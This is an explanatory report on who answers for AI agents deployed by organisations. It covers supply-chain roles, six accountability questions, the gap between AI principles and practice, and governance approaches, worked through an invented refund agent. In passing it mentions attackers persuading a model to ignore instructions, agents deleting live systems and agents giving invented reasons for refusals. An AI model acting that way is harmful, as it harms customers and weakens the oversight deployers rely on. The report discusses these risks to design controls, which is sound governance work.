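# Accountability questions for organisations that deploy AI agents

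## AI agents at work and the six questions of accountability

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal that someone gives it. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents, write code, update records and pay out money. When an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, somebody has to explain what happened and put it right. Published AI principles usually call for accountability, but often without specifying who is accountable. Accountability here means the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. This duty is hard to assign for agents because several companies supply the parts and several people inside one organisation decide how the agent runs.

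*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research literature and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. An organisation that counts its agents by one definition may therefore miss some that another would include.

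### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from automation

A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides whether to act on it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. A clerk who reads a chatbot's advice and then issues a refund has made a decision and can explain it. If an agent issues the refund, there may be no person who made the decision and can explain it.

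*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes every agent as running a loop: it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A single prompt or a fixed workflow has no such loop, but chess engines and some rule-based automation do, as Reid and colleagues point out. Current agents differ from these because the loop contains a general-purpose language model, which chooses steps from instructions in ordinary language and can attempt cases that no programmer listed in advance.

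A programmer can explain a fixed rule's result by reading the rule, but can't explain an agent's action this way. Identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and its context shifts, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries. Running the case again may not reproduce an error, so whoever has to explain it depends on records from the time.

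Most agents in business use have fairly little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, found that 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. About half mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and models have improved a great deal in the year since the data were collected. Still, Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern when they consulted firms in mid-2026, with internal agents whose output staff can check and customer-facing agents that have narrow tasks and strict limits.

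### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses a customer-facing agent to handle refund requests. The agent can settle requests of up to €200 by itself, and it settles 2,000 a day, averaging €60 each. Another 200 a day exceed the limit and go to a person. One decision in 100 is wrong. The retailer configured the agent on a platform rented from another company, and the platform runs on a third company's language model.

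When a customer tells a retailer that a kettle arrived broken, the model in the retailer's AI agent processes the message and selects the next step. Its instructions, which the retailer wrote in plain English, contain the returns policy, and its memory holds the customer's earlier messages. The model can call three software tools, which look up the order, issue the payment and send an email. Permissions limit what each tool can do, so the order tool can read an order but not change it, and the payment tool rejects any amount above €200. The logs record each message, tool call and result.

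This breakdown broadly follows the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA counts permissions as one kind of control, alongside automatic filters on the agent's behaviour and requirements for human approval. It prefers limits in the surrounding software, which the model cannot override, to limits in the model's instructions. If the retailer wrote "never refund more than €200" into the instructions, the model could lose track of the rule, or an attacker could persuade it to ignore the rule.

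Different people make the parts of an AI agent that handles refunds. An outside company supplied the model, customer service wrote the returns policy, and an engineer who has never read that policy may have set the permissions. A mistake in any of these parts can lead to a wrong refund.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's approval. People often confuse the two, so IMDA illustrates them with agents for software engineers. One such agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking first, but it cannot change files or reach outside systems, so it has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy.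 *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, though it calls the reach of the tools "agency", and treats the two as independent.

The retailer could change the agent's action-space or its autonomy separately. If it also let the agent edit customers' bank details, the action-space would grow but the autonomy would stay the same. If it made a clerk approve every refund, the agent would have less autonomy but the same tools. This requirement is an approval checkpoint, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. IMDA gives a payment above a preset amount as one example.

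Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of, so a better model need not be given more of it. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role, which may be an operator who gives the commands, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer who only watches. The retailer's staff are observers when the refund agent handles refunds up to €200, and they decide larger refunds themselves. If Feng and colleagues are right, "the agent was autonomous" is a poor excuse for a bad refund, because somebody chose that level of autonomy and can be asked why.

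### The parties in the chain

In IMDA's account of the supply chain, the model developer trains the model, a platform provider supplies the environment in which agents run, and an application developer assembles an agent for a particular job. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own operations, and the user is the person who deals with the agent or relies on its output. "Provider" covers any company that supplies the model, the platform or the finished agent. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as a bank does when it builds and deploys its own agent.

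The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the Act's definitions to thousands of recorded AI incidents, using two language models to do the coding. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between the models ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system and from 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. A deployer presumably knows its own role, but these figures suggest that outsiders, usually including the person harmed, find it harder to tell from public records who put a system to work than who built it.

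Each party in the chain knows only part of how an agent works and is used. Staufer and colleagues describe the case of HubSpot, a business software company whose customers create agents by filling in templates. The agents use a model from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot foresee every use a customer will find for an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, in this kind of arrangement, placing every obligation on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

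An alternative is to divide responsibility according to what each party shaped. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes roughly this, with the developer answering for the system's basic capabilities and known failure modes, and the provider and deployer answering for the choice of application, the audience, the safeguards and the warnings. This seems fair, but it works only if someone can establish which part failed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which several agents together approve a payment in error. One plans, one retrieves information and one executes, each within a narrow remit, and the logs are fragmented. An investigator may be unable to tell which component or design choice caused the mistake.

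### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes responsibility, liability and accountability in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, though the three words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. Responsibility can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences, in practice a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Accountability, for the OECD, is an expectation that people and organisations can give reasons for what they did and will act to do better after a bad outcome. Under the definition at the start of this section, the accountable party must also bear consequences. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly argue that corporate disclosure holds a company to account only if those who receive it can impose consequences.

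Suppose an employee of the retailer mistypes the returns window in the agent's instructions, and the agent starts refusing valid claims. The employee is causally responsible. The head of customer service, who owns the refund process, is accountable and has to explain the refusals and correct them. The retailer may be liable to the customers.

The agent can appear in the first of these roles, as a cause, but not in the other two. It has no money and no legal standing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that an AI agent cannot owe a legal duty, so the law must place the duty elsewhere, for example on the deployer. In their opinion article *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) make the moral version of the argument. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant use the word for a being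 that can give itself moral law and can therefore deserve blame. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system is autonomous in the philosophers' sense, and that talk of "autonomous behaviour" after a failure ends the inquiry too early. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, there are still people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

That is a persuasive argument that there are always people behind the action, but it leaves open which of them should answer for it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a disagreement on this point. Regulators argue that the deployer should be responsible, but practitioners reply that a deployer can struggle to oversee every agent and every decision, and they worry about agents that keep running with no clear human owner. Naming an owner is much easier before anything has gone wrong. The Australian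 Signals Directorate recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies.

### The six questions

"Who is accountable?" is too broad a question to assign to anyone. It breaks down into six narrower ones:

1. Who signs off, which means deciding on the record that the agent may operate within stated limits?
2. Who monitors what the agent does, and keeps records from which someone else could reconstruct it?
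3. Who intervenes while the agent is working, to approve, correct or block an action?
4. Who is liable if the agent causes harm?
5. Who reports an incident, meaning an event in which the agent causes harm or comes close to causing it?
6. Who can stop the whole process, and decide what happens next?

In a small firm, one person could hold most of these roles. In a larger one they tend to fall to different people, because they require different skills, authority and access at different times. Sign-off happens before launch and requires authority over budgets and risk. Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs and requires technical skill. The person who intervenes must be present when the decision is made and know the subject, which at the retailer means recognising a genuine complaint about a kettle. Stopping the agent requires administrator rights on the platform, which the head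 of customer service may not have.

The law determines who is liable, and the retailer cannot transfer liability to an employee by writing a name on a chart. Reporting duties can also extend beyond the deployer to other companies in the chain. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Organisations also separate some responsibilities deliberately. Reid and colleagues would extend to agents the old rule of organisational control that no single actor should be able to both initiate and approve a consequential action. They also want an answerable party for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it. At the retailer, customer service owns the refund process and engineers own the guardrails, so two different parties may be answerable for the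 same agent.

IMDA published a case study of how the professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft sections of its internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A technology risk team advises on controls. The unit that built the system maintains it and monitors for changes in the underlying model, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. These roles cover sign-off, monitoring and intervention reasonably well, but none of them includes reporting an incident outside the firm or shutting the system down. That omission may be harmless for a tool that writes first drafts, but it is more serious for the refund agent, which makes 2,000 payments a day before anyone reviews them.

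## Why principles such as fairness and transparency often stay aspirational

AI principles are short published statements of the values that an organisation wants its systems to respect. By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had issued at least 84 sets of them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared these documents and found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. A retailer can publish a commitment to both values without changing how its refund agent works, and critics have been pointing this out for almost as long as the principles have existed.

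### The early critique

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine, because AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put their interests first. A private developer owes that kind of duty mainly to shareholders. Medicine also has long-standing norms, revised after scandals, as well as ethics committees and precedents that turn principles into rules for clinical practice. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working.

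Mittelstadt also pointed out that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on the rules they derive from it. Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that reasonable people interpret it in conflicting ways. Two companies can endorse the same statement about fairness and build systems that treat the same customer differently. Each step from a principle to a technical requirement involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification.

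Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn argues that a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already decided to build, that its engineers have little training in ethics and work in a culture that ignores it, and that the company faces no consequences for breaking its principles. Munn's example is an advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles, but which had no power to veto them. Munn considers the principles dangerous as well as useless, because they use up money and expertise that could go to auditing, accuracy and wider questions of justice. This last argument assumes that resources are fixed, and Munn gives no figures to support it.

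*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) already described the gap between principles and practice as large.

Both critics draw on research into codes of ethics, which are similar to AI principles but older. Munn reports an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told some software students and professional developers to consider their profession's code, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. The experiment tested only a single instruction, so it can't show what years of training and enforcement would do. Mittelstadt cites a more informative meta-analysis of earlier studies of behaviour at work. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

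### What practitioners report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed what people inside companies report about this work, using 161 peer-reviewed studies whose researchers had dealt directly with industry practitioners. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average. Twenty-eight studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people at their work, and two ran controlled experiments.

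Up to 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and a few who believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, most participants could explain why these principles mattered, including people with no formal responsibility for them. The best evidence of this shift comes from Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad move towards taking AI ethics seriously.

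Companies also created jobs for AI ethics specialists and for engineers who work only on responsible AI. Fairness testing became more routine. Developers in the early studies discovered bias "by happenstance" or after the public complained, whereas many in studies since 2023 described established in-house procedures. Some teams now look for bias in their data before they build a model. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

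More than 120 of the 161 papers found that practitioners, even those assigned to responsible AI work, often lacked the expertise or training for it. More than 120 also described employers who put building and releasing AI systems ahead of this work. Over 100 reported that the available policies, checklists and tools were too general for the particular product, industry or stage of development. Practitioners described fairness reviews that had to fit into a product team's timetable, and documentation that had become only a compliance exercise.

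This kind of evidence has many limits. Interviews record what people say about their work, so they can show that a developer now talks fluently about fairness testing, but not that customers get fairer decisions. Only two of the 161 studies are controlled experiments, so nobody can say with much confidence which checklist or committee causes an improvement. The number of papers that report a problem also doesn't show how many companies have it. A problem that appears in 120 papers may be common, or researchers may routinely ask about it. Most of the trend over time comes from comparing different people at different firms, and later studies may have recruited more specialists simply because there were more to recruit.

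The coverage is also uneven. Most of the studies concern older predictive models, such as those that might score a loan application, and generative AI appears in relatively few. Researchers have mostly talked to engineers, designers and responsible AI staff, and much less to the procurement, legal and compliance staff who matter when a deployer rents its agent from someone else. Nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind it covers, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

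### What companies report

Surveys of companies are shallower but cover many more organisations. The best-known contrast between policy and practice comes from the AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026). The institute belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which administers private settlement of commercial disputes. It surveyed 500 senior legal, technology and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million. Of these organisations, 87% had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% of respondents said that these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% said that the structures were good but applied inconsistently, and 20% reported a significant gap between policy and practice.

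The 22% reflects leaders' opinions of their own organisations, and each respondent was left to interpret "effectively". The figure could be too high, since executives have reasons to think well of their own programmes, or too low if the most experienced leaders apply the strictest standard. Still, most of the people in charge of these policies don't claim that the policies work well.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies worldwide and measures something different, namely what companies disclose. A language model read each company's public reports and policies and recorded only what they stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries. An AI strategy was public at 43.7% of companies, and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee. The figures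 fall as the questions get closer to daily operations:

| What the company discloses | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
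| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

This table covers only what companies publish, so a company that names an owner for every system in an internal handbook looks the same as one with no owners. That probably explains much of the gap between these numbers and the 87% in the arbitration survey, where respondents could describe private policies and all came from sizeable organisations. Ten investors who want more disclosure also back the foundation's project. Even so, companies that publish principles have little reason to hide the name of the person who applies them. Thomson Reuters reported in February 2026, from an earlier sample of 1,000 companies, that 71% of those with an AI strategy included principles such as "ethical" or "safe".

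Employees may not know that the principles exist. In the Institute of Business Ethics' international survey, *Ethics at Work*, 30% of employees were aware of AI ethics guidelines at their workplace, while 71% knew of written standards for general business conduct. In 2026 the institute and its research partner Acteon published interviews with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how staff use generative AI. According to CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026), many of these leaders said that their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI output, and some had no clear way to verify how staff were using it. Without such a check, an organisation can't tell whether it is following its own principles. The interviews concern employees who use AI tools, and an agent that acts without an employee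 present would presumably be even harder to observe.

### Six possible causes

*Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024), a review of earlier research, groups the causes into five areas: abstract guidelines, difficulty reconciling values, difficulty measuring success, fragmented development, and a lack of internal advocacy and accountability. Critics often add a sixth, that companies reward people for releasing products. The evidence is stronger for some of these six than for others.

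Abstract wording is the most popular explanation, and practitioners often complain about it, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, reviewed by Deng and colleagues, organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. When the AAA-ICDR Institute asked where governance breaks down, 57% of respondents named the definition of technical requirements, where vague language would cause problems. Slightly more, 58%, named incident response and escalation, yet a company can decide whom to contact when an agent goes wrong without first defining fairness.

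Conflicts between values are harder to fix, because some of them are mathematical. Suppose the invented retailer's agent receives 1,000 requests a day in English and 1,000 in French. The French version of its returns page is badly translated, so more French-speaking customers ask for refunds that the policy does not allow. In both languages, the agent gets 1% of valid requests and 1% of invalid requests wrong.

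| Per day | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid requests | 900 | 800 |
| Valid requests that the agent refuses | 9 | 8 |
| Invalid requests that the agent pays | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all requests approved | 89.2% | 79.4% |
| Share of valid requests refused | 1% | 1% |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 8.3% | 3.9% |

Whether this agent is fair depends on how fairness is defined. If it means that customers with valid claims face the same risk of refusal in either language, the agent is fair. If it means equal approval rates, the agent disadvantages French speakers. If it means that refusals should be equally reliable for both groups, the agent disadvantages English speakers, because refusals of their claims are twice as likely to be mistaken.

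More careful programming would not remove the conflict. If *v* is the share of requests that are valid, *e* the share of valid requests that the agent refuses, and *f* the share of invalid requests that it pays, then the share of refusals that are mistaken is *ev* / (*ev* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *v*)). When *e* and *f* are the same in both languages but *v* differs, this share must also differ for any agent that refuses some valid and some invalid requests. Somebody must choose which kind of equality matters, because the word "fairness" does not specify it.

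Another problem is that companies often lack a fairness measure that they understand and chose beforehand. Free software toolkits now offer many such measures, and the studies in Deng and colleagues' review show growing use of them. In one of those studies, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model. The retailer could do the same with the table above by publishing only the row with two identical figures.

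Dividing work between companies and departments makes each of these choices harder. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see what its suppliers decided. The same problem occurs between departments. The AAA-ICDR Institute found that IT takes part in AI governance decisions at 80% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams at 35%. Respondents most often named collaboration between legal, technical and business teams (68%) as the factor that separates effective governance from ineffective. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, counts supply-chain thinking itself as a barrier, alongside organisational culture and whether people have the power to act.

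Principles often have no owner. Only 15.4% of companies say they can trace an ethical impact to somebody responsible, and interview studies describe similar gaps, such as nobody knowing who was supposed to keep the documentation up to date. It is less clear that appointing an owner would solve much. In the arbitration survey, 63% of organisations with extensive AI deployment had a clear escalation process, against 3% of those with limited deployment. Companies may learn to assign responsibility as they gain experience, or those with limited deployment may have had nothing to escalate.

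The sources disagree about incentives. The complaint Deng and colleagues heard most often was a lack of organisational support, and practitioners describe short deadlines, understaffed teams and pushback from leaders whenever a review might delay a launch. Some leaders interviewed by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon also described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. But only 6% of respondents in the arbitration survey chose adequate resources as what most separates good governance from bad, the lowest share for any option. Executives may be reluctant to blame budgets they set themselves, and staff have their own reasons for wanting bigger teams. The two groups may also be describing different problems, since a well-funded team can still have no say over the launch date.

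In the four reviewed studies that asked practitioners to rank principles, privacy always came first, while the order of the rest varied. Privacy is also the principle with the most law behind it, including Europe's data protection regulation. Practitioners could care about privacy for other reasons, such as its longer history in software, but the ranking is consistent with the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, which found that codes worked only where somebody enforced them. Clearer wording would help the people who have to apply a principle, but this evidence suggests it would probably change little at a company where ignoring the principle has no consequences.

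### The case for principles

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question the metaphor of a gap between principles and practice that must be bridged. The metaphor assumes that the two are separate, that work moves only from principle to practice, and that neither changes in the meantime. In fieldwork with three startups that were actively working on their principles, Ruster and Davis instead found that principles and practices were intertwined, influenced each other, and shifted as circumstances and values changed.

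If that is right, another toolkit for carrying principles across to engineers may be the wrong response, and a company would do better to revise its principles and practices together. However, three startups that were already making an effort are a small and favourable sample. In a firm that small, the person who writes the principle may well sit next to the person who writes the code, whereas at the retailer the two may never have met, so "gap" seems a fair word there.

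Other defenders accept that principles are vague but argue that the vagueness is useful. No system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so a principle can name the value and let organisations choose the measure that suits each application. A good guideline then requires the organisation to make that choice, act on it and tell people what it chose. Defenders also argue that a lack of enforcement is a fault in the institutions around a principle rather than in its text, and that management standards or regulation can provide the enforcement.

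Principles are also useful because no list of rules will cover every case in advance, and staff need something more general to guide them in the rest. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a photograph of the damage, and a blind customer with a broken kettle can't take a usable one. Following the rule means refusing the customer, but a clerk who knows that the company has promised fair treatment has a reason to make an exception and to ask for a change in the rule.

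This defence is convincing, but it depends on a person who meets the case, has the authority to depart from the rule and expects support for doing so. When an agent refuses the request at two in the morning, there may be no such person. Mittelstadt would probably accept much of the defence, since he objects to relying on principles alone and treats disagreement over what they mean as a sign of serious ethical thinking. Munn's claim that principles are useless is harder to sustain, because Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners in the US and UK first became aware of these issues when their employers introduced policies on them, and awareness has improved more clearly than anything else since 2019.

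### Making "our refund agent is fair" checkable

To make the sentence something a person can check, the retailer needs a measure, a threshold, someone to do the checking and a consequence. The retailer and all the figures here are invented.

The head of customer service chooses to measure fairness by comparing the share of valid requests that the agent refuses in English and in French. The returns policy promises a refund to everyone with a valid claim, so this measure tests whether the company keeps that promise equally in both languages. Equal approval rates would be a poor measure because, to match the English rate, the agent would have to approve 98 more French requests a day, of which at most eight would be valid. The other 90 would cost about €5,400 a day.

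The retailer can't get this number from the agent's records, which show what the agent decided but not whether it was right. So each week the retailer has a reviewer decide again on a random sample of 200 refused requests in each language. If 8.3% of the English sample were wrongly refused, that implies about 63 mistakes among the week's 756 English refusals, or about 1% of the roughly 6,300 valid English requests.

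The retailer decides that the rate may not exceed 2% in either language and that the two rates may not differ by more than half a percentage point over four weeks. A single week is too short because, with samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 0.8 points, and a manager who reacted to every such difference would soon stop believing the figures. Over four weeks, chance produces differences of up to only about 0.4 points.

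An agent that approved every request would score perfectly on the first limit while paying out about €18,000 a day in invalid refunds, so a second limit is needed. The reviewer also checks 100 approved requests a week, and more than three invalid ones count as a failure.

The reviewer works in the finance department, reads both languages and does not report to the head of customer service, so that customer service isn't checking its own work. Approved and refused requests are mixed together and the agent's decisions are hidden, to keep the reviewer from simply agreeing with them. At four minutes each, 500 requests take about 33 hours, nearly a full working week. A company that doesn't pay for a review like this has no basis for claiming that its agent is fair.

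If the French rate breaches a limit, the agent can no longer refuse requests in French, and staff decide them until the figures recover. Staff already handle 200 large requests a day, and this would add about 206, roughly doubling their load. The retailer also reopens the earlier refusals and pays the customers it wrongly turned away. The head of customer service explains the failure to the board, and the extra staff time comes out of the customer service budget, which gives the department a good reason to fix differences while they are small.

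The agent in the table passes this test, with 1% in both languages. Yet every day about a hundred more French speakers than English speakers ask for refunds they can't have, apparently because a bad translation on the retailer's returns page misled them. Many people would call that unfair, but the measure will never detect it because the agent applies the policy correctly. To find the bad translation, somebody has to ask the broader question of why the French requests are so often invalid.

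### Doing the same for transparency

A retailer that says "Our refund agent is transparent" leaves open who should be able to see what. An auditor might want a complete record of each decision, whereas a customer who has been refused a refund mostly wants to know why, whether a person was involved and how to object. The retailer starts with the customer. It has to weigh transparency against fraud prevention, because revealing exactly which signs of fraud the agent looks for would help dishonest customers avoid them. It decides that every refusal must cite the rule in the returns policy that the agent applied and the fact that triggered it, such as a delivery date 45 days ago, but need not disclose its fraud checks. If a fraud check is the real reason, the agent may not invent another one and must pass the request to a member of staff.

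The message's statement that software made the decision and its link for requesting a human review can come from a template that the model cannot edit. The threshold for both is 100%, and an automatic test can check every message.

A person needs to check the reasons given for refusals, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match the case. The finance reviewer already reviews 400 refusals a week. After deciding each one, the reviewer compares the message the customer received with the order record and the policy. The retailer measures the share of messages that cite both a rule that applies and a fact that is true. It sets the threshold at 98%, which would still allow about 44 faulty messages among some 2,200 refusals a week.

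If a refusal gave a false reason, the retailer cancels it and a member of staff decides the request afresh, even if the refusal was correct on other grounds. If the overall rate falls below 98% over four weeks, the agent can no longer write its own reasons and must choose from an approved list, which the head of customer service has to write and keep up to date. The company would then be accepting stiffer, less specific messages to make sure that what it tells customers is true.

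## Four views on how to make an organisation answer for its agents

The invented retailer checks its refund agent every week because its managers decided to. Other companies may need outside pressure, or at least a method to follow. There are four main views on what would work. Singapore's government and the main standards bodies want organisations to name responsible people and document how they manage risk. Some computer scientists would build limits into the software. Some legal scholars would rely on existing law, enforced after harm occurs. The European Union sets detailed duties in advance.

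### Name people and document the process

Singapore's IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, stressed in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that humans are ultimately accountable for what agents do. IMDA wants to stop responsibility from spreading across teams and suppliers until no one clearly holds it.

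The framework has four dimensions. In the first, assessing and bounding risk, the deployer starts by considering whether the task needs an agent at all, since a fixed workflow is sometimes better. The deployer then estimates how much damage a mistake could do. This depends on the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A mistake becomes more likely with greater autonomy, a more complex task and more exposure to outside systems. The deployer limits the agent accordingly and gives it an identity of its own, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Some risk always remains, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept it.

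The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. Senior leaders decide which uses of agents to permit. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cyber security staff set minimum protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts define outside suppliers' obligations. People approve certain actions, especially irreversible ones.

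The third dimension is technical controls and processes. Teams test the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, and repeat the tests to see how much the results vary. They then release the agent gradually, monitor its behaviour and review any later changes. The fourth dimension is end-user responsibility. Organisations tell users what the agent can do and which data it can access, and train employees who work with it, partly so that they keep the skills to do the job themselves.

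Two older documents take a similar approach to AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has such a system and follows it. The auditor checks, for example, that leaders have set an AI policy and assigned responsibilities, and that staff assess risks, run internal audits and correct the faults they find. The organisation chooses what the certificate covers, which may be a single division. The certificate does not certify that any particular agent is safe, accurate or lawful. If the retailer held one, customers would know that it has a procedure for assessing agents before launch, but not how often the refund agent is wrong.

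The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" includes documenting who is responsible for what, "map" means establishing a system's context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers dealing with them.

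The best argument for this approach is that somebody has to decide what an agent is for and how much risk to take, and software can't. A manager who accepted the role in writing can't easily claim later that it belonged to another department. An organisation can also start without waiting for new laws or technology. But naming someone achieves little if that person has no power. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a survey by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer. That person often could not halt a deployment when a risk emerged.

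### Build the limits into the software

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi think documents and committees are too slow for agents. They cite a security report of attackers using AI to move from one system to another in 27 seconds, before a person could read an alert, assess it and cut off access. That was a break-in, and few refunds are as urgent. But IMDA also warns that agents can act too quickly for people to stop every unauthorised action before it does harm.

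Desai and Riedl, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue more generally that computer science can address legal concerns about agents better than new rules modelled on human agents can (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The technical infrastructure around an AI agent already constrains it, arguably more strongly than the law constrains a person acting for someone else. For example, a shop assistant who ignores a spending limit may lose the job afterwards, but software without permission to make a payment can't make it at all.

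An access control is firmer than a written instruction because it operates outside the model. The model can only request a tool, and the surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the request into an action. An access control is ordinary code that checks the request before anything happens, so the refund agent's €200 limit holds whatever the customer wrote and however the model interpreted it. A written instruction is only part of the text the model reads, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

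The main rule for setting these controls is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. IMDA adds that permissions should generally expire after a set time or session, and that the agent should not be able to pass them on. A person also should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who can't see customers' bank details could not create an agent with access to them.

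With only the €200 limit, the retailer's agent could pay out €400,000 in a day if it malfunctioned and paid the maximum on all 2,000 requests. The retailer could also make the payment tool refund no more than the customer paid for the item, and only to the original card. Since requests average €60, the worst day at that volume would then cost about €120,000, and a fraudster could not divert the money to another account. A cap on the number of payments per hour would protect against a sudden jump in volume.

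However, permissions can't be used to separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones, and the agent's 20 or so wrong decisions a day are all within its permissions. IMDA accepts that fixed rules work poorly for some risks, such as harmful content, which can take many forms. For these risks, it recommends filters that use AI models. It also notes that current permission systems are poorly suited to agents that act for several people with different rights, or that create further agents to help them. An organisation can also only restrict what it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs from agents that interact with others on a shared platform or the open internet, where the organisation's own controls cover less and less of what can go wrong.

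Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway that would decide within a tenth of a second whether to permit, modify or block each action, or refer it to a person. It would keep a tamper-evident record of each decision. They have compared the design with three past incidents but not yet tested it in use, so it is unclear how often it would block legitimate work.

### Enforce existing law after harm

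A third group would leave the choice of safeguards to the organisation and make it pay if they fail. They argue that a retailer knows its products, customers and fraud problems far better than a legislator, and that a retailer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find the most cost-effective safeguards. General law also covers agents that no AI statute mentions, and it doesn't become outdated whenever the technology changes.

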